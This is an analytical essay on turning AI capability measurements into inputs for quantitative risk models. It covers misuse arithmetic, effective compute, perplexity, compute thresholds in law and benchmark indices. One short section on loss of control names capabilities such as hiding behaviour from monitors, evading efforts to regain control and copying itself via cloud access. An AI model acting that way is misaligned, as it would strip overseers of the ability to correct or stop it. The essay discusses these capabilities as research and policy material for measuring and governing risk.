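# Using capability evaluations as measured inputs to AI risk models: effective compute, time horizons, and cyber and biological tests

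## What a risk model needs from a capability measurement

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, such as writing working software, breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through a laboratory procedure. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing groups run them, and people increasingly use the results to judge how much harm a system could help to cause. That judgement requires a risk model, which is a description of how harm could come about, broken into factors that each have a probability or a quantity. At least one factor depends on what AI can do, and a measured value used to set such a factor is a capability input. Test results are hard to use this way because they come as percentages of puzzles solved, index points or hours, while the factor might be the yearly number of ransomware attacks on small firms.

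Most AI companies do not use a risk model. Their safety frameworks name a level of capability and attach precautions to it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that these frameworks, unlike practice in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative threshold for risk. The US aviation regulator, for example, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of who would attack whom. But a developer that measures only capability cannot tell how much its precautions reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough.

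### A simple model of misuse

In the simplest model of misuse, the harm to expect in a year is a product of four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this form to cyberattacks and estimates the factors with a six-step method that relies heavily on expert judgement. In an invented example, a hundred criminal groups each attack twenty firms a year, one attack in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 2,000 attacks, 100 successes and $20 million of damage. This is the baseline, the harm expected with little or no help from AI. If an AI system lets each group attack thirty firms and raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, the two increases multiply, and the expected damage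 more than doubles to $48 million. The extra $28 million is the marginal risk.

AI can affect all four factors. Step-by-step help allows people who lacked the skill to attempt attacks, automation lets each attacker try more often, and better tools raise the chance of success. Damage grows if attackers can go after larger and better-defended victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised the estimated harm above the baseline, and no single factor accounted for the increase. The team produced these figures by running a simulation on estimates from human experts and language models, not by measuring observed losses, and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The finding that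 several factors contribute seems more useful, since it suggests that a modeller who lets AI change only the success rate will probably leave out a good part of the effect.

A risk model usually needs to split the chance of success further, into the chance of completing each step of the attack. In these models an attack fails if any step fails, so the overall chance is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier ones worked. If four steps each have a 90% chance and a fifth has a 10% chance, the attack succeeds about 6.6% of the time. Perfect AI help on one of the easy steps raises that to 7.3%. Help that increases the hard step's chance from 10% to 50% raises it to 33%. A test score can therefore rise sharply without changing the risk much if the test covers steps that attackers already manage.

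Other models are coarser. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose approach Murray and colleagues review, multiply three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows from the misuse.

### Faster research and loss of control

Misuse needs a person who wants to cause harm. Harm could also come about without one, and then different capabilities matter.

One such pathway is AI that speeds up AI research. If AI systems do more of the work to build their successors, every dangerous capability arrives earlier, and defenders and regulators have less time to prepare. The pathway depends on skill at research and engineering, from debugging code to choosing the next experiment, and a risk model needs an estimate of how fast capabilities are advancing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently tried to estimate that speed inside the developer Anthropic.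 According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a capability that the older trend placed two years away would arrive in one. METR thinks that AI doing research probably explains most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have little evidence for judging the cause.

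The other pathway is an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and people deploy it where it has or can gain the access to do damage. The capabilities include hiding behaviour from monitors, planning and acting alone in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. Experts disagree on which combination or level of these would be enough. Deployment matters a great deal because an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run the same model. A risk model also can't use a world without AI as the baseline for this pathway, as it can for ransomware.

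### Capability, propensity, uplift, safeguards and risk

People often use these words loosely, and a risk model goes wrong when one of them stands in for another.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A capability is something a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a more exact definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A failed test can therefore mean either that the system cannot do the task or that the test did not bring the ability out. Propensity is how likely a model is to take a harmful action it is able to take. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example that a model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refrain. Uplift is the difference between what a person or group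 achieves with AI and without it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, access limits, monitoring and containment meant to keep a capability from causing harm.

A locksmith's capability is that he can open any front door on the street within five minutes if he tries. Timing him measures this capability, but not the other factors that determine the risk of burglary. His propensity is how likely he is to open a door uninvited, which for most locksmiths is close to zero. If a burglar gets into two houses a night with a crowbar and six with the locksmith's help, the locksmith gives him a threefold uplift. The safeguards are the proof of address that the locksmith asks for and the log that his employer keeps. The risk is the street's expected loss to burglary in a year, which depends on all of these factors, plus how many burglars live nearby and what people keep at home.

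The burglar's uplift of three is a ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, so 1.0 means no enhancement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends this form. Ratios suit a model that multiplies factors, since the baseline factor times the ratio gives the new factor. They work less well for probabilities, because a step that already succeeds 30% of the time cannot become five times as likely to succeed.

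Capability and propensity are also harder to separate in a test than in theory. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capabilities on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of offering opinions beyond one's knowledge, and found that differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. For instance, a model that avoids every risk can fail an item it has the skill to solve. A modeller who reads that failure as missing ability will set the factor too low.

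A risk model also needs a separate value for safeguards. The nine cyber models assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they bypassed the safeguards or because they modified a model whose weights anyone can download. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of capability, but the resulting harm estimate does not describe a well-guarded system. Evidence about access and defences must come from a source other than the capability test.

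### Four kinds of measurement

Four kinds of measurement supply most candidate inputs.

- Effective compute counts the arithmetic operations that went into training a model and multiplies them by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date, in units of FLOP (one operation each). It could inform the date at which a level of ability is likely to arrive.
- A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into one score in points. It could inform the speed of general progress, the factor at the centre of the research pathway.
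- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%; its unit is minutes or hours. It could inform how much of a long project, whether an attack or a piece of research, an AI system can complete without help.
- Domain tests in cyber and biology count the tasks a model solves, the attack steps it completes in a simulated network, or what people achieve with and without its help, and the unit is a percentage, a number of steps or a ratio. They could inform the chance of success at a particular step, and how many people are able to attempt it.

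Of these measures, effective compute is the least directly tied to actual harm, and developers have mostly used it to schedule tests. Since nobody can run evaluations constantly, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a safety buffer, in which the developer sets the pass mark so that a model that passes is still a certain amount of effective compute, or a certain number of months, short of the dangerous level. One weakness of the buffer is that developers can now raise a model's ability by using more computation when it runs, and a count of training operations misses that gain.

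Domain tests measure something much closer to the harm, but they are also proxies. Checking whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI would be unethical, so an evaluator can instead check whether the AI helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. Someone then has to judge how much of what it takes to build a weapon the test covers.

### Questions to ask of a candidate input

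Any candidate measurement is likely to have faults. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways a benchmark can mislead a decision-maker. All 26 carried significant risk on at least one of five dimensions, including correctness and longevity. The scores are rough because they rest on reviewers' judgement of public documents, but harsh scoring is unlikely to explain why every benchmark carried significant risk. For a risk model, five questions matter most.

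A capability measurement should inform a specific, named factor in the risk model. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives the example of an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to that threat, but it becomes relevant if it also has basic skill at exploiting weaknesses and moving between machines. In practice, the match between measurement and factor is often poor. For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues looked at two dozen benchmarks and kept two, neither of which tests social engineering. Their estimates for factors that depend on tricking people therefore rely on scores from hacking puzzles and software flaws, a limitation they acknowledge.

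A risk model needs a capability measurement whose scale has meaning. Index points can't be used to estimate harm until someone ties a score to an observable outcome. Hours seem more meaningful, but equal steps in hours need not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed METR's time horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A risk model that adds the same amount of risk for every doubling of the horizon would treat the two increases as equal.

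METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. If a factor in the risk model scaled in proportion to the time horizon, this input alone would give the harm estimate a more than twelvefold range. The modeller should carry the whole interval through the calculation.

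A risk model needs a test that still discriminates among the best models, and tests lose this ability quickly. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 the leading score was 55%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models complete almost all of it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warned that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a test saturates, two models with the same score may differ greatly in the risk they pose, and the modeller cannot see the difference.

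For each capability measurement used as an input, the modeller has to record which kind of task it bounds and whether the bound is lower or upper. For dangerous behaviour, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst result that testers find as a lower bound on the worst that could happen, and holds that current tests generally cannot rule out a harmful capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that forecasts built on benchmark horizons dramatically overestimate the length of real research task that an AI system can finish. Both can be right about the same measurement, since it may understate what a model could do on similar tasks with better tools and prompting, and overstate what the model does on messy work inside a company.

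## Estimating effective compute

Effective compute is the only one of the four measurements that a developer can estimate before a model exists. Someone with good records can usually estimate training FLOP to within tens of per cent, but published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from none to sixtyfold.

### Counting the operations

Someone who has the hardware records can count training FLOP this way:

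training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Someone who knows the model's design can use a different formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments that make up its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training software performs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust them. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward this total.

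Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Training took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, which gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The two estimates differ by about 15%, which is small for this field. Developers of most leading models publish neither set of figures, so outsiders have to guess them from prices, response speeds and the size of data centres.

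### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods allow a developer to reach the same performance with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this as the fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If a score that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP one year takes 3 × 10^24 the next, efficiency has tripled. Then:

effective compute = training FLOP × gain in algorithmic efficiency since the reference date

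Suppose efficiency triples every year and a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP two years after the reference date. Its effective compute is 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is what the developer would have needed to match the model's performance using methods from the reference date.

Some definitions also multiply by a third factor, the growth in FLOP per dollar. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) do this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* to compare developers with different budgets. A count that starts from FLOP already includes the benefit of cheaper chips, so a modeller who applies a growth rate that includes this third factor to such a count will count that benefit twice.

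Three estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are in common use. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 3x a year. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 6x, with a range of 1x to 50x, using a model that places many benchmarks on one scale. In the same month the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated 16x to 60x for catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that some model has already reached.

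These differences compound. If training compute grows 5x a year, roughly the recent trend for leading models, it grows 25x in two years. Efficiency gains of 3x a year multiply that by 9, so effective compute grows 225x. If the gains are instead 60x a year, they multiply it by 3,600, and effective compute grows 90,000x.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Growth in effective compute over two years |
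|---|---|---|
| 1x | Epoch AI, low end | 25x |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues | 225x |
| 6x | Epoch AI, central estimate | 900x |
| 16x | MIRI, low end | 6,400x |
| 50x | Epoch AI, high end | 62,500x |
| 60x | MIRI, high end | 90,000x |

A 400-fold disagreement about effective compute implies a much smaller disagreement about performance, because performance improves slowly with compute. A model's loss, its average error at predicting text, falls as a power of effective compute, and Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate on a task takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By that rule, 225x cuts the error rate to about 43% of its starting value and 90,000x cuts it to about 17%, so the two error rates differ by a factor of about 2.5. These figures are only a rough guide, because the rule makes the strong simplification of treating every token of an answer as an independent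 draw.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates hold different measures of performance fixed. Ho and colleagues used the accuracy of text prediction, so their figure leaves out improvements in the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Epoch AI's figure uses benchmark results, so it includes those improvements, along with any tuning that raises benchmark scores and little else.

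Catch-up progress also differs from progress at the frontier. A developer that follows the leader can train on a stronger model's outputs and copy methods that others have shown to work, and neither helps the leader advance. The 90,000x in the table therefore probably overstates how fast the best models improve. MIRI's range is better suited to estimating how soon a smaller group could afford an ability that only the richest companies have today, which affects the number of actors in a misuse model.

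The gain also seems to depend on the size of the model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, a figure from Ho and colleagues. Their tests of the period's main innovations on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding estimates from other papers brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Much of the remainder came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

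A small difference between two scaling laws is enough to produce this effect. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP, and the exponent in the new method's power law is 10% larger. To match the new method, the old one would need 1.6 times as much compute when the new method uses 10^22 FLOP, and 3.2 times as much when it uses 10^25. A multiplier estimated from small experiments will therefore be too low for a frontier developer, and one estimated at the frontier will be too high for an amateur with a few chips.

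### What the count misses

Even a perfect count of training operations would now say less about ability than it did a few years ago.

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. A FLOP used in one stage does not produce the same ability as a FLOP used in the other. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its immediate predecessor because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. GPT-5 is nonetheless the better model, so ranking the two by training compute would put them in the wrong order.

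The only evidence that GPT-5 had a large enough efficiency gain to make up the difference is its performance. A modeller who works out effective compute from performance can't then use it to predict that performance.

The count also leaves out the compute used to run the model, which lets a reasoning model write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models o1 and o3 allow a rough comparison of training and run-time compute. The company trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and the improvement was about what o1 would have gained from writing three times as many tokens.

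Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a different error because the small model acquires some of the large one's ability. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 10^24, counting only the small model's training misses 99% of the compute that contributed to its ability. Outside estimates also omit undisclosed training runs, so they are best read as lower bounds on frontier compute.

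### Perplexity as a shared measure

Another approach is to measure how well the pretrained model predicts text instead of estimating effective compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed this as a common measure for the industry and published the company's results.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Give the model a text it has not seen, and for each token look up the probability that the model assigned to it in advance. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

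log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.77, so the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

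On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's recent models score below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

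In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the whole series of 13 models. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. The chart also includes an internal model, which a count of public releases would miss.

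Loss depends on effective compute, so a chart of log-perplexity against training FLOP would let outsiders estimate OpenAI's efficiency gains directly. Any improvement larger than expected from the extra FLOP must come from better methods or data. OpenAI plotted its results against dates instead, and Raschka would still like to see them plotted against FLOP.

The measure's most serious weakness seems to be that it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar scores, as do GPT-4.5 and the later GPT-5.5. Yet hardly anyone would call GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 similarly capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without changing its perplexity.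 A developer bound only by a perplexity limit could stop pretraining just short of it and keep adding reinforcement learning.

Comparing models from different companies is difficult because companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same 100 bytes of text equally well. If the first splits the text into 25 tokens and the second into 20, their log-perplexities per token might be 0.8 and 1.0, although both total 20. Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes the difference, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that companies may need to report such a figure, called bits per byte. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's because the model uses the same tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test set. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The problem may also affect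 comparisons within OpenAI's own series, since the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this.

Differences in training data are a harder problem, which bits per byte does not solve. OpenAI's test set comes from its own codebase. In remarks reproduced on the web page *gpt 4.5*, OpenAI staff call this code their best held-out text because they know it is not public, so a model can't simply have memorised it. But a developer that puts more code into its training mix will probably score better on this test, whether or not its model improves at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that the test is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

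The test set is also small, which Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A larger test set, or a second one of ordinary prose, would help settle the question. Until then, the broad fall from 0.99 to below 0.8 looks more reliable than the exact steepness of the recent part of the curve.

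The lowest possible score is also unknown. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would score above 0. If the floor for this test set were 0.6, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove nearly half of the avoidable error remaining at 0.76. If the floor were 0.3, the second fall would remove only 15%. The same step on the chart could therefore correspond to very different increases in effective compute.

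A perplexity score does not show which abilities a model has. OpenAI can match scores to abilities only in hindsight, and Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear in advance that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. Mowshowitz adds that scores and abilities both improve over time, so their correlation is weak evidence that one drives the other. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy.

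Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. He has not proposed a first limit or a date. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks its drawbacks would need correcting before it could be the basis for a limit. That seems right. Perplexity records one company's pretraining better than any outside estimate of effective compute does, but it would make a poor limit by itself.

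### Compute as a trigger

Laws that regulate powerful AI models mostly identify them by raw training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and explicitly counts reinforcement learning and other later training. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below the two American ones.

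None of these laws adjusts its compute threshold for algorithmic efficiency, so models trained with that much compute become more capable over time. The American threshold is 10^26 FLOP and the European one is 10^25. If efficiency improves 3x a year, training that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 25 months. At 6x a year this takes 15 months, and at 60x it takes less than seven. After that, a developer could match a model that just meets the American threshold today while staying below the European one. Legislators can revise the thresholds, but they would need to know which efficiency estimate to use.

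Distillation creates a similar gap. New York's legislature tried to close it in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Anthropic tried to account for efficiency when deciding how often to test its models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger and added a second one, for six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining. The second trigger was sensible because later training can raise ability without raising effective compute much. But the fourfold trigger still depended on the efficiency estimate. With training compute growing 5x a year, effective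 compute quadruples in about six months if efficiency improves 3x a year, and in about three months if it improves 60x. Version 3.0, from February 2026, rebuilt the policy around regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its models as a whole.

Compute remains useful for screening. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and a regulator can check the figure against chips and electricity without access to the model. The threshold for closer inspection can be low, because the inspection will show if a model that crosses it is harmless. Most people who build AI systems use far less than 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level doesn't affect them.

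Compute cannot show whether a model has a dangerous ability. The amount that matters differs by field. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP for general models and 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even within one field, what a model learns depends on its data. If a developer replaces every virology paper in the training text with the same amount of cooking advice, the compute stays the same, but the model would probably be less helpful to someone trying to make a virus.

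## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

A single benchmark rarely stays informative long enough to give a risk model a steady input. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to be hard even with a search engine. When researchers published it in November 2023, GPT-4 answered about 39% correctly, and guessing would score 25%. Two years later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 92% correctly, so later models can improve by at most about eight points. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so measuring a longer trend requires combining several of them.

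A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. This deals with two problems that keep a simple average of the percentages from working. The average falls when testers replace an easy benchmark with a hard one, even though no model has become worse. Developers also report results on different benchmarks, so two models may have few tests in common.

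### Ability, difficulty and slope

The best-known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded it. Each model has one number, its ability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between ability and difficulty:

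expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper, compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that halfway point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but it saturates sooner. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that test designers face this trade-off when they choose questions: a wider spread of difficulty covers a wider range of ability, but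 gives noisier results.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 130 and 150. Three models would then have these expected scores:

| Model | Ability | Easier benchmark (130) | Harder benchmark (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 27% | 5% |
| B | 140 | 73% | 27% |
| C | 160 | 95% | 73% |

In practice, the calculation runs the other way, from scores to abilities. Rearranging the formula turns a score p into a gap:

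ability − difficulty = ln(p / (1 − p)) / slope

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both tests. For example, model A might take only the easier of two benchmarks, model C only the harder one, and model B both. A score of 27% means a model is about 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, and 73% means it is about 10 points above. If B scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one, the benchmarks are about 20 points apart. If A scores 27% on the easier benchmark and C scores 73% on the harder one, A is about 10 points below the easier benchmark and C is about 10 points above the harder one, so C is about 40 points more able than A.

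That conclusion depends heavily on B. If B's developer had tuned it to the easier benchmark, so that it scored 88% there, the benchmarks would seem 30 points apart and C would seem 50 points ahead of A. With many models and many overlapping tests, one tuned model distorts the result much less, but a habit shared by many developers could still distort it. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and sees some evidence that those who release their models' weights do so more aggressively. To limit selective reporting, it runs some evaluations itself and collects others from independent leaderboards.

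The example also takes the slopes as known. Epoch AI estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or compute. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about the model's ability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the group has moved to a Bayesian fit to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model.

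Because the fit is joint, new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition of Epoch AI's data and 153.1 in the September 2026 edition. Changing the set of benchmarks can also change scores. Anthropic's own version of the index has recently steepened, and according to Benjamin Todd, it probably uses more internal benchmarks.

### The frontier since 2023

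These are some of the models that held the record in their class, reasoning or non-reasoning, when they came out, with scores from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
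| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models, starting in September 2024, and another to the non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The frontier advanced by 14 points a year on the reasoning line and by 6 on the non-reasoning line. The reasoning line also began almost 5 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Reasoning models thus seem to have brought both a jump and faster progress, and a single line fitted to the whole period will not separate the two.

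The newest record is higher than this trend implied. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. Extending the September trend to that week gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. A score at the top of the interval is only weak evidence of faster progress, because it comes from a single model and the change of fitting method may have shifted the scores slightly.

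The ranking of the leading models can also depend on the index. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 on the ECI but is three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index.

### What a point means

The zero and the unit of the ECI are conventions. Epoch AI shifts and rescales the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, GPT-5's score would be 67% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rather than 15% higher, with no change in either model. A 15% higher score therefore does not mean that a model is 15% more capable.

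Ratios between rates are safer because they stay the same whichever two numbers Epoch AI picks as anchors. For example, a rate of fourteen points a year would still be 2.3 times a rate of six points a year if both were converted to a scale with different anchors. Similarly, a room that warms twice as fast as another in Celsius also does so in Fahrenheit.

But "2.3 times as fast" assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. They are equal in one technical sense: on a given benchmark, equal steps multiply the odds (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by the same factor. With a slope of 0.1, every 10 points multiply the odds by about 2.7. This follows from the choice of a logistic curve. Stretching the top of the ability scale and changing the shape of the curve to compensate would fit the same benchmark scores exactly as well, so the scores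 alone aren't enough to determine which scale is right.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index. When it launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If this held exactly, and the successors to a model with a one-hour time horizon gained 10 points a year, the horizon would be 4 hours after one year and 16 after two. The second year's gain in hours would be four times the first year's, even though progress on the index had not accelerated.

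Percentages on a single benchmark would give yet another picture. On ARC-AGI, going from 130 to 140 index points raises the expected score by about 21 percentage points, the next 10 index points add about 47, and the 10 after that add about 24. Someone who watched only that benchmark would see progress speed up and then slow down, even if the index rose steadily.

The same change in a single measure can be reported as very different speedups. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of time horizons at about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. Counted in doublings per year, progress became 2.1 times as fast. The yearly growth factor became 3.3 times as large, and the yearly percentage increase, which rose from 200% to 900%, became 4.5 times as large. For a risk model, the useful figure is the one in the same unit as the factor it informs. If a factor depends on how long a task an AI system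 can finish, the modeller needs the growth in hours. Growth in index points would have to be converted to hours, and that conversion may change over time.

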